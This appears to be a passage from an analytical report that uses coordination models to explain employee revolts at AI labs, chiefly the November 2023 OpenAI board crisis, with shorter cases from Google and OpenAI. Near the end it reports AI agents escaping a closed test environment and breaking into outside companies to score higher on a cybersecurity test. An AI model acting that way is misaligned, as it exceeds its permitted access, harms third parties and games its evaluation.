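| Narrow conspiracy | 198 | 0 |
| Neither | 254 | 305 |
| Broad popular support | 11 | 71 |

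Larger attempts succeeded far more often, as any model of coordination would predict. But the data don't record how many people took part, so the paper assumes that conspiracies involved less than 10 per cent of potential participants and popular coups more than 90 per cent. The way people classified the events may also explain part of the pattern, since a plot that the authorities discover early will look like a conspiracy and fail.

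In simulations with the fitted model, making countries more democratic by one standard deviation would have reduced the number of coups by about 7 per cent, because coups would have been less rewarding. More reliable information would have barely changed the number of coups or their success rate. It would mainly have prevented large coups that failed, but the sample for this simulation contained only three.

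Counterintuitively, governments that had done more to protect themselves against coups appeared weaker, perhaps because governments that expect a coup take more precautions. A comparison of AI labs could mislead in the same way if the boards that most feared a revolt adopted the strongest protections.

The study cannot show whether coups are self-fulfilling, because it assumes that signals are accurate enough for only one equilibrium to exist. It also assumes that people attempt a coup whenever the benefit is positive, however strong the government is, which rules out their holding back because they expect others to hold back. It is mainly useful to labs because it separates how much people want a revolt from how likely one is to succeed. For example, better pay for loyal staff might reduce the number of revolts without making a board more likely to survive one.

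### From strangers to colleagues

The students in these experiments were mostly strangers who could not talk and had perhaps €20 at stake. Colleagues know one another, and Chierchia, Tufano and Coricelli (2020) note in *The Differential Impact of Friendship on Cooperative and Competitive Coordination* that people commonly assume friendship makes it easier to coordinate without talking. But familiarity was not essential in Szkup and Trevino's experiment, where students with accurate signals were about as bold when they met a new partner in every round as when they kept the same one.

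Group size may be a greater obstacle. In experiments from 1990 that Heinemann and colleagues discuss, groups of 14 to 16 people never coordinated on a better outcome when it required every member, while pairs did. In their own experiment, no group settled on a cutoff that required more than 12 of the 15 players to attack. The attacks that needed more than 12 also offered the smallest prizes, so this isn't a firm limit. But the result is a reason to doubt the formula when it predicts that a good job offer will let staff overturn a decision even if that takes 90 per cent of them. Talking or seeing a list of signatures may help a large group do better than the students, who played in silence.

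The students also played many rounds and saw the results. Most lab employees will have had no such practice before their first revolt, so they may behave more erratically than the students did in later rounds.

No single lab will have enough revolts to repeat the coup study, but a lab could compare groups of staff during one dispute, as Chen and colleagues compared funds.

| What to compare | What the models predict | What would count against them |
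|---|---|---|
| Staff whose pay depends heavily on colleagues staying, and staff whose pay does not, after the same news | The first group joins more readily | Both groups respond equally |
| Staff who are not eligible for a rival's job offer, before and after it becomes public | More of them join, because they expect eligible colleagues to | Only eligible staff respond |
| Staff who had already heard a story privately, before and after a newspaper prints it | More of them join after publication | Publication changes nothing for them |
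| Staff with the same opinion of the decision but different guesses about turnout | Those who expect a larger turnout join more often | Only opinions matter |

The job-offer comparison may be the most useful, because an offer that staff cannot accept gives them no new reason to leave. If they join the revolt after hearing about it, they are probably responding to what they expect others to do. They might also take the offer as a sign that the board is weak, so a survey would need to ask about that too.

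In a survey, someone who has already decided to sign may overestimate how many colleagues will, so researchers could mistake a result of the decision for its cause. It would be better to survey staff before a letter circulates and match their answers to signatures later. The results would also have to stay sealed until the dispute was over. If staff learned that most of their colleagues expected a revolt, the survey would itself become a public signal and could start one.

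## Was the OpenAI revolt of November 2023 self-fulfilling?

Nobody surveyed OpenAI's staff before they signed, so the evidence about their reasons is what people did and said that week and what a few later said under oath. Most of the sworn testimony comes from *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who left its board in 2018, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. A jury in Oakland, California, heard the case in spring 2026.

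The revolt was self-fulfilling if Altman's dismissal would have stood had staff expected it to. That depends on how many employees would have acted regardless of what their colleagues did, and on how much pressure the board could withstand.

### Five days in November

OpenAI's board had six members that autumn: Altman, president Greg Brockman (the chair), chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and outside directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the outside directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). They told Murati that night. Microsoft, a major investor, got one minute's warning, according to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's timeline, *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend* (2023).

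The announcement came at 12:28 p.m. on Friday, San Francisco time. The board's only stated reason was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the ..." and that this had hindered its work. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company within hours. Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor, resigned too.

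On Saturday, The Verge reported that the directors were discussing Altman's return. Altman's side wanted them to resign by 5 p.m. The directors let that deadline pass, and then another at 5 p.m. on Sunday. Reporters wrote that the directors had agreed in principle to resign, but that the two sides could not agree on who would replace them or whether the board would clear Altman of wrongdoing. Meanwhile, hundreds of employees posted hearts online to show that they wanted Altman back.

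On Sunday night the board appointed a new chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming company Twitch, and said in a statement that it "firmly stands by its decision". Dozens of employees announced they were leaving. At 11:53 p.m. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft, "together with colleagues".

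The staff letter followed within hours. At 5:15 a.m. on Monday, Sutskever publicly wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, and he signed the letter too. In an early count, 505 of the 770 employees had signed. A later count was about 650, and by the end of the day the total was 745 or 747, depending on the report.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, Pacific time, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him. The signatories did not get everything they asked for, because they had demanded that every director resign. Altman also got less than he asked for. He accepted an investigation and did not immediately regain a seat on the board.

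### What each signal changed

| When (San Francisco time) | What staff learned | What it mainly changed |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 12:28 p.m. | The board has dismissed Altman and given a one-line reason | Beliefs about the board's strength: it was united enough to act, but staff could not judge its case |
| Friday night | Brockman and three senior researchers have resigned | Beliefs about others' actions |
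| Saturday | The directors are discussing Altman's return | Beliefs about strength (weaker) |
| Over the weekend | Hundreds of colleagues are posting hearts | Beliefs about others' actions |
| Sunday night | The board has appointed Shear | Beliefs about strength (stronger) |
| Sunday, 11:53 p.m. | Microsoft is hiring Altman and his colleagues | The outside option |
| Monday, 5:15 a.m. | Sutskever regrets the decision | Beliefs about strength (weaker) |
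| Monday | The letter has 505 names, then 650, then about 745 | Beliefs about others' actions |

From Saturday's reports, each employee learned that the board might give way and that everyone else now knew it might. The reports seem to have had some basis, because Altman complained in a text to Murati the next night that the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". If the directors had kept those talks secret, staff would have had less reason to think that pressure was working.

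The hearts were weak evidence of who would quit, since posting one involved almost no effort or risk. But they let employees roughly count Altman's supporters before anyone had published a letter. Altman and Brockman may have helped increase that count. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of the two men calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup". Employees who knew about such calls had some reason to discount the hearts.

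Shear's appointment is harder to explain with the models. It was public evidence that the board would not back down, which should have weakened the revolt, yet the revolt grew. Microsoft's offer, which arrived the same night, may explain why, and the equation for a global game with a public signal shows how it could have done so. The numbers below are invented, except for the precisions, which are the same as before (α = 10 and β = 25).

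| Event | Public signal of strength (z) | Cost ratio (c) | Critical strength (θ*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that the board may give way | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| The board appoints Shear | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Microsoft offers jobs | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.91 |
| Sutskever changes sides | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.95 |

In this example, appointing Shear would have protected a decision with a strength of 0.5 until Microsoft announced its offer. Sutskever's change of sides would have added little, because the offer had already made nearly every decision vulnerable. Without the offer, the same change would have raised θ* from 0.33 to 0.67.

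Nadella testified that departing staff had begun "talking about creating a new company", and that he had wanted to keep the team that built the technology "one way or the other" (Field and Lopatto, 2026, covering the trial for The Verge). Microsoft therefore had reason to make the offer whether or not it would bring Altman back. But Murati saw Nadella as a way to reverse the decision, and told Altman on Sunday night that she was "hoping Satya can help undo this".

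Sutskever, the director who changed sides, missed much of what staff were reading. He testified that he avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not at first know of Microsoft's plan to take in OpenAI's staff, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). But he had attended a meeting at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back. A private warning like this can be enough to sway a single director, without the public signals that coordinate a large staff.

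In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever recalled Toner replying at that meeting that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. The letter's signatories quoted a similar remark back to the board. In the models, a board that seems willing to lose all its staff is strong, so staff should be slower to challenge it. But the remark also gave staff reason to think the board might not try to save their jobs. That made staying look riskier, so they had less to lose by threatening to leave.

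### Was the dismissal a safety decision?

The directors did not mention a safety dispute when they announced the dismissal. Shear checked the reason before taking the job, and wrote that the board "did not remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". In a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2024), Toner denied that a technical advance had frightened the directors. She said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board and misrepresented what was happening at the company, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. At the trial she described a "pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause", according to Fortune (2026).

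Murati's testimony is mixed on whether safety was behind her conflict with Altman. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes her as testifying that her problem with him was "about Sam creating chaos" and not about safety. But *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she also testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Sutskever said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence. During the crisis, Murati told Altman that the directors did not want his "hand on agi".

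Others saw a personal conflict. On the Sunday morning, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed colleagues that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" over various issues (Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *The fate of civilization is at stake*). Altman testified that the directors had refused to explain what they meant by a lack of candour. He told the jury that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and felt bad about the "misunderstandings" with the board (Lopatto, 2026). A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in March 2024 that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal", but OpenAI never released a written report of the firm's findings.

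These accounts can be reconciled. A board that depends on its chief executive for information cannot check the company's safety work if it doubts what he tells it. The directors could therefore have acted because they distrusted him, with no particular safety dispute in mind, and still have thought they were reducing risk. If so, the dismissal was indirectly a safety decision.

OpenAI's board never asked staff to accept less money or slower progress in return for a safer model. The revolt is therefore good evidence of how a lab's employees respond when a board removes a popular leader without explanation, but weaker evidence of how they would respond to a pause that the board justified on safety grounds.

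### Anger, equity and the fear of collapse

People could have signed for several reasons, and each of them implies something different about who would sign and when.

| Main reason for signing | What one would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The board was wrong | People who shared the board's concerns abstain | At least two of the people who had supplied those concerns signed |
| Fear for equity | Those with the most shares sign first | The senior executives signed first, but they had other reasons to lead |
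| Fear of collapse | People sign because they expect others to leave | Three signatories testified to this |
| Fear of retaliation | Supporters of the board sign late and regret it privately | Almost everyone signed, but nobody has published the order below the first names |
| Differing thresholds | Each group of signatures brings in the next | The count rose in steps, as most counts would |
| Copying the better informed | Good evidence for the board's side stops the revolt | The board released no evidence |

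Staff were angry at the board. The signatories told the directors that they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" and complained that they had never received written evidence against Altman. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's long-term safety team with Sutskever, called on the board to resign. Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). Someone who signed for reasons like these would probably have signed regardless of how many others did.

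However, an employee could think the directors had behaved incompetently but were right about Altman. Sutskever had written them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and he stood by it at the trial. Murati, who had given him most of its evidence, also stood by her criticisms of Altman, though she said she had wanted him to remain chief executive. Both names were among the first twelve on the letter. The number of signatures therefore does not measure how many people thought Altman had been honest with the board.

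Staff also had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI was a few weeks from completing a tender offer for employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after Altman returned. But employees with shares would benefit from the sale whether or not they had signed. Shadmehr estimates that the marginal person's chance of being decisive is one divided by the size of the group. By that estimate, an employee of a 770-person company who hoped to sell $1 million of shares would gain about $1,300 on average by signing. That might outweigh the small risk of signing a cautious letter. That gain can't explain the last hundred signatures, because by then one more name would hardly have changed the odds.

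The share sale also made the threat less credible. Anyone who moved to Microsoft would have lost the chance to sell, unless Microsoft made up the difference. A signatory who cared only about money would have wanted the board to believe in an exodus without having to leave. But someone who thought the sale had already fallen through would have had little to lose by leaving.

Nobody has published figures on how signing varied with employees' shareholdings. Sutskever, who perhaps had the most reason of any signatory to think about money, said in his deposition that he had not worried about losing his equity that weekend. Reuters reported that his stake was worth about $5 billion by November 2025. He had put a large fortune at risk by voting to dismiss Altman, so equity explains that vote poorly, although it could have contributed to his reversal.

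The testimony about a possible collapse is more direct. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed only because she feared staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She understood Altman's return to be "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate", according to a Business Insider report that Sarkariforms reposted. Murati said that OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Sutskever gave a similar reason for his reversal. CTech quoted him as saying, "had I not done this, the company would be destroyed".

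Each of these signatories was making a prediction about colleagues. OpenAI had the same models on Monday as on Thursday, so it could disintegrate within days only if its staff left or its backers withdrew their support. Someone who expected nearly everyone to stay and work for Shear would not have had this reason to sign. These signatories wanted to prevent an exodus, but each name they added to the threat of mass resignation made an exodus look more likely to everyone else. This is strategic complementarity of the kind that the theoretical models assume, but it arises from concern for the company rather than from individual rewards or penalties.

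Campbell's case also shows that a board can lose the support of safety-minded employees, the ones it most expects to keep, when its decision seems likely to ruin the lab. In the ten-person lab, five people who would be ashamed to join could protect the board's decision by abstaining. But Campbell, who shared the board's interest in safety, signed because she thought a ruined OpenAI would be worse for safety than one with Altman in charge.

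This evidence calls for caution because the witnesses spoke more than two years later, and signing for the company's sake is a more flattering motive than money or fear. Musk's lawyers called Campbell, in a lawsuit that OpenAI describes as mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The three witnesses are also a tiny and unrepresentative sample of about 745 signatories. But what two of them wrote at the time fits their testimony. On the Monday morning, Murati asked Nadella for a public statement of support so that OpenAI would not "lose researchers to Demis or Elon", the heads of two rival labs. Sutskever wrote in his apology that he would do everything he could to reunite the company.

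### Silence, thresholds and copying

When 97 per cent of a workforce signs something, some of the signatories may not mean it. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for when people publicly express an opinion they don't hold because their honest one would bring trouble. Kuran used the idea in *Now Out of Never* (1991) to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including those who led them. Each person weighs the discomfort of pretending against the danger of speaking out. As public opposition grows, the danger shrinks, and people who had seemed loyal change sides one after another.

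Over the weekend, the pressure on OpenAI employees to hide their real views probably shifted from favouring the board to favouring Altman. On Friday, attacking the board meant criticising people who had just dismissed the chief executive. By Monday evening the board looked likely to lose, and signing the letter was safer. Only about 25 names were missing, so Altman could easily have learned who had not signed if he returned. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support him.

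Some evidence fits Kuran's account. According to CTech, Sutskever testified that he had not expected staff to welcome the dismissal or "to feel strongly either way".

A surprise like that could arise because staff hid their opinions or because a director misjudged opinions that nobody was hiding. Campbell signed a letter whose tone she may not have shared, but she said she did so because of the threat to the company and did not mention retaliation. A secret ballot would have separated these motives, because it would have changed the votes of people who signed out of fear of Altman but not of people who feared a collapse.

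Kuran also warned that people adjust their memories, or at least their stories, to suit whoever won. Employees who stayed under Altman had reason to remember their enthusiasm. Campbell, Murati and Sutskever had all left OpenAI by the time they testified, so they, like others who left, had reason to remember their doubts.

Even if everyone signed sincerely, they may have differed in how many others had to sign before they would. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, gives each member of a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 starts a riot, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the threshold of 1 is changed to 2, the first person riots alone, because everyone else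 is waiting for at least two others to act. The two crowds differ only in one person's threshold, but an observer who saw only the outcomes would think the first crowd was much angrier.

The same arithmetic shows how much the first signatures can matter. Suppose that the average employee of a 770-person company will sign a letter once 25 per cent of colleagues have, and that these thresholds follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. On these assumptions, the letter stalls at about 4 per cent, or 31 names. But if twelve executives sign first, regardless of what anyone else does, it keeps gaining names until nearly everyone has signed.

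OpenAI's letter did begin with twelve prominent names. Murati's came first, then those of the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, and the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Many employees would have seen their own boss's name before deciding. Granovetter's model doesn't explain why people have the thresholds they do, so it is compatible with people signing out of anger, fear or calculation. Testing it would require the time of each signature and a record of which names the signatory had already seen.

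Employees may also have copied people who seemed to know more, but an information cascade based on Sutskever's and Murati's signatures would have rested on a misreading of both. Staff knew that Sutskever had voted for the dismissal, so when he signed they could reasonably infer that the case against Altman no longer held. By his own account it still did, and he had changed his mind about the consequences of the dismissal. Most staff did not know that Murati had helped to build the board's case, so they would have taken her signature as the independent judgment of an executive who had worked closely with both sides.

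These explanations fit different groups of staff. Anger and loyalty to Altman are the most likely motives of those who resigned on Friday or posted hearts on Saturday, before anyone could be sure of a job at Microsoft. Fear of a collapse explains why people who distrusted Altman or shared the board's concerns joined the revolt. Retaliation and copying are most plausible for the last hundred or so people to sign, but there is little evidence for either.

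### Would the decision have stood?

Suppose 20 per cent of staff would have left with Altman whatever others did, 77 per cent would have followed only if they expected an exodus, and 3 per cent would never have joined. A decision with a strength of 0.1 would then have been overturned in any case, while one with a strength of 0.5 would have been overturned only because people expected it to be. Neither the size of the committed group at OpenAI nor the strength of the decision is known.

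The board's conduct suggests that its decision was fairly hard to overturn. The directors let two deadlines pass and hired a new chief executive in the middle of the crisis. When Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send them the staff letter, she replied that it "wouldn't matter", because they "don't care if everyone quits". They did not give way when 66 per cent of staff had signed, or when about 84 per cent had. If they were waiting to see how many staff would sign, the revolt needed nearly everyone's signature, including those of reluctant signatories such as Campbell, and would have been self-fulfilling. But the directors may have spent Monday and Tuesday negotiating terms, in which case a much shorter list might have been enough.

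Other evidence suggests the board was weak. The directors had reportedly agreed in principle to resign on the Saturday or Sunday, before Microsoft's offer and before the letter. Investors were pressing for Altman's return, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power. That pressure might have forced the board to compromise even if most staff had stayed. But the investors were partly worried about losing the staff, so it is unclear how hard they would have pushed if nobody had seemed likely to leave.

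The board also discussed merging with Anthropic as a way to survive an exodus. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have run the combined company. In her testimony, Toner called the merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". It would have given the board a second group of capable researchers, so a larger share of OpenAI's staff would have had to leave to force the board to reverse its decision. CTech reported that Sutskever opposed the idea and that the talks ended when Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

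Expectations probably turned a large revolt into a nearly unanimous one. Whether the dismissal would have survived a smaller revolt is much less certain, and further testimony is unlikely to settle it, because nobody can observe what the directors would have done in that case. The formula θ* = 1 − c doesn't help much either, because it predicts that almost any board decision would be overturned once Microsoft had made it easy for staff to join the revolt. The outcome therefore fits a model with one equilibrium as well as a model with several, and it also fits a board that was too weak to survive whatever staff did.

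We also cannot tell from one revolt which signal mattered most, since Shear's appointment, Microsoft's offer and Sutskever's apology all came within a single night. We cannot tell how common such revolts are either, because reporters covered this one extensively but would have had little to write about if OpenAI's staff had grumbled and gone back to work.

### A fuller explanation, or a later date

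Murati pressed the directors to justify the dismissal more fully. Toner complained that Murati could have done so herself by telling her team how much her own concerns had influenced the board. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow", Toner testified, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". The board and Murati were each waiting for the other to make the decision legitimate. Murati became the first name on the letter, but if she had publicly supported the decision, she would have been the visible large player whose choice leads others to stay out.

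An explanation protects a board's decision if it persuades some employees to stay out of a revolt whatever their colleagues do. With a cost ratio of 0.1, θ* is 0.90. If the board persuades 20 per cent of staff to stay out, only the other 80 per cent can revolt, and θ* falls to 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. Decisions with a strength between 0.72 and 0.90 would then survive.

Explaining the dismissal might also have changed Microsoft's behaviour. Nadella testified that when the board gave him no details of why it had dismissed Altman, he concluded that it was "sort of amateur city", according to Lopatto. If he had found the reasons serious, he might have waited before offering jobs to everyone. In the example with Shear's appointment, that delay would have helped the board more than any statement to staff. But Nadella also had an investment to protect, and good reasons for the dismissal would not have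 made OpenAI's researchers less valuable to him.

The board's evidence might not have held up if published. Sutskever said in his deposition that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. The memo relied on what Lightcap and Kwon had supposedly said, but he said he had not checked Murati's accounts with either of them. He called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". Lightcap and Kwon signed the letter immediately after Murati, and they could have disputed the memo within hours of its release. Toner acknowledged that the directors had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side before they acted. An independent investigation completed before the vote would have given the directors a stronger case to publish, but it would have been hard to keep secret from Altman.

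Even an excellent explanation from the board would not have removed Campbell's reason for signing, because her fear that OpenAI would disintegrate without Altman did not depend on what she thought of him. To persuade someone like her, the board had to show that enough of her colleagues would stay, and for that it needed the support of senior researchers more than it needed evidence of Altman's conduct.

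If the board had waited until the tender offer closed, staff would have had one less reason to be angry, because they could not have blamed the board for losing them the sale. They would then have had less reason to reward colleagues who joined a revolt or resent those who abstained. Suppose this lowers the reward for joining, g, from 3 to 2 and the penalty for abstaining, p, from 2 to 1, in the units of the earlier lab example. The cost of joining, k, is 2 without an outside job offer and 0.5 with one.

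| | θ* before the share sale | θ* after the share sale |
|---|---|---|
| No outside job offer | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Microsoft offers everyone a job | 0.90 | 0.83 |

On these assumptions, a later date helps the board a lot if staff have nowhere else to go, but very little if Microsoft is ready to hire them all.

Delay was also risky. The dismissal needed four of six votes, and exactly four directors supported it. Sutskever had kept his memo from Altman because he feared that Altman, if he learned of the discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear". A few more weeks would have given Altman time to win over one of the four or bring in new directors. The share sale could also have worked against the directors, because employees who had just sold shares could more easily have afforded to quit. But Sutskever had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year, so the board had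 some choice about when to act.

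## Have other leaks and staff letters at AI companies worked the same way?

The only known case of most of a frontier lab's staff threatening to leave was in November 2023. Staff at AI companies have also organised smaller protests through petitions, internal arguments and leaks, and some got results within days. These cases help show whether publicity prompts staff to act as the models predict, and whether they tend to act for or against oversight.

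### Google's ethics council

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an eight-member outside council to advise it on AI. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) described the council as a complement to Google's internal governance. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The following Monday, a group called Googlers Against Transphobia began circulating a petition to remove her because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Within days, nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outside experts and advocates had signed, according to Common Dreams (2019). On 4 April, Google closed the whole council, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

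Google's announcement was the public signal, and staff had practice responding to such news. Gizmodo's *Google Gives Up on AI Ethics (Board)* described Google workers as increasingly good at organising quickly. About 20,000 of them had walked out the previous November over the company's handling of sexual harassment.

The petition drew only about an eighth as many people as the walkout, and signing it involved no threat to resign. It succeeded because the council was easy to disband, having no power over Google's products and never having met. In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, Irina Raicu, who runs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year would have had much effect. She also criticised Google for not explaining how it had chosen the members.

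Google may have feared losing the council's members as much as angering its staff. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, had already resigned, saying the council was not the right forum for him, Business Insider reported. An advisory council depends on its members' reputations, so each resignation makes it harder for the rest to justify staying, and one can lead to others even in a group of eight.

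The petitioners had asked Google to remove one member of the council, but they helped end the whole council. In *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (Bryson, 2019), a council member wrote that the group would have spent a full day of its first meeting testing Google's draft policy on face recognition. Apart from November 2023, this is the only episode covered here in which staff helped undo an oversight arrangement, and they did so in the name of better ethics.

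Any serious consequences fell on the organisers. Meredith Whittaker, who had worked on the petition, wrote that after Google closed the council, she was told to give up her work on AI ethics if she wanted to stay. Claire Stapleton, who had helped organise the walkout, wrote that managers had told her she would be demoted. Google denied retaliating, according to *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts* (Kowitt, 2019). If the two women's accounts are right, joining the protests was much safer than leading them, as one would expect if a company can punish a few people but not thousands.

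Other protests at Google failed. In December 2020, nearly 600 employees signed a letter supporting Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who said the company had fired her (Kahn, 2020, *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*). Gebru did not return. In April 2024, workers held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to Israel. Google fired 50 people, according to an employee writing in The Nation (2025), and kept the contract. Google would have lost revenue and an important customer by cancelling Nimbus, whereas closing an advisory council caused it some embarrassment.

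### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company. Those who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. According to the passage quoted by Willison (2024), even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it.

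This last rule prevented common knowledge because each person who left learned the terms but could not tell colleagues about them. Jacob Hilton, a former researcher, wrote that he had signed only to keep his equity, while Daniel Kokotajlo gave up his equity so that he could speak, as Fortune reported. The provision had existed since 2019 and remained unchanged for five years while people knew about it only privately.

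The provision lasted less than a week after the leak. Altman apologised the next day and said he had not known about it. The following Wednesday, he and two other executives answered questions about it at a staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On Thursday, OpenAI removed the wording from its standard contract and released most former employees from their promise not to criticise the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

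The speed of the change fits the theory that publicity lets people act on what they already know. But many current employees had probably never seen the terms, so the leak also gave them new facts. The two effects are hard to separate, as with the tweets about Silicon Valley Bank. Nobody published a petition or a count of those who complained, and OpenAI had other reasons to give way. It said it had never taken back anyone's equity, so it was giving up a threat it had not used. It had also just lost Sutskever and Leike, and would not have wanted to give other researchers a reason to follow them.

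The change let employees resign in protest and criticise the company without risking their vested shares. In April 2025, 12 former employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One of them, Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees", according to Fortune (2025). Protecting the shares of departing employees helps staff who think a lab is reckless, but it would equally help staff who wanted to resign over a board's safety decision.

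### The president's political donations

In 2026, OpenAI employees objected to personal political donations by the company's president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund (a "super PAC") that backs candidates friendly to the AI industry. The fund said that another $25 million would follow in early 2026. Some employees saw the donations as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

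On 1 June, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed employees a draft of a blog post on AI policy and political activity, as Lovely (2026) reported in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*. OpenAI wrote in the published version that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days after publication, Brockman told staff in a message that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

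The New York Times revealed this concession on 30 September, more than three months after Brockman had written to staff, so the press did not trigger it. OpenAI employees could see one another's comments, and who supported them, on the company's messaging system, which could make the criticism common knowledge without a newspaper.

According to Lovely's headline, employees brought about the result, but the second donation was already overdue by the end of March, so Brockman may have been having doubts before OpenAI published its post. The group's reputation was also suffering outside the company. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival fund, attributed the reversal to pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI. Some of the best-known pressure came too late to have caused the reversal. OpenAI employees announced in July that they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, and more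 than 100 Democratic campaign workers wrote an open letter against Leading the Future in September, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*.

Nobody has reported how many employees complained or whether any threatened to leave. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that some of the biggest political donors at OpenAI supported Alex Bores, a congressional candidate whom Leading the Future opposed. These donors took some risk, because public records show that they opposed a senior executive. Brockman saved $25 million by backing down. Leading the Future had other wealthy backers, and Bores lost his primary.

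### A statement that no lab opposed

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow the automation of AI research if that became necessary. Former OpenAI researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an October letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that 394 of the signatories were from OpenAI, less than a tenth of its staff.

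Signing carried almost no risk. Anthropic's chief executive signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories demanded nothing that their employers were resisting, so the statement doesn't show how many would defy an employer.

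The statement may still affect what staff expect of one another. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed it because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Such common knowledge would be pointless if the labs were in a true prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' headline suggests, but useful in a stag hunt. The signatories described pressure not to slow down "unilaterally", which is compatible with either.

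The list could also discourage a revolt against a future pause. If 9 per cent of staff were certain not to join because they supported the pause, a θ* of 0.90 would fall to 0.82. The effect would be larger if the supporters included researchers whom others follow. But people who signed in favour of slowing all labs together might still object if only their own lab slowed down.

### A pause without a known revolt

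OpenAI gave its staff a chance to object that summer. On 21 July, it revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, the company announced it was pausing some model work and slowing the release of a new model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra posed a "critical" cybersecurity risk.

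News reports on the pause mention no staff letter, threat or resignation against it. If anything, the pressure favored the pause. Several senior people who had worked on safety or ethics had recently left OpenAI, though Axios did not give their reasons. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause.

| | Altman's dismissal, November 2023 | Partial pause, August 2026 |
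|---|---|---|
| Visible incident | None | Agents had broken into other companies' systems |
| Stated reason | One line about Altman's candour | A specific risk that the company could not rule out |
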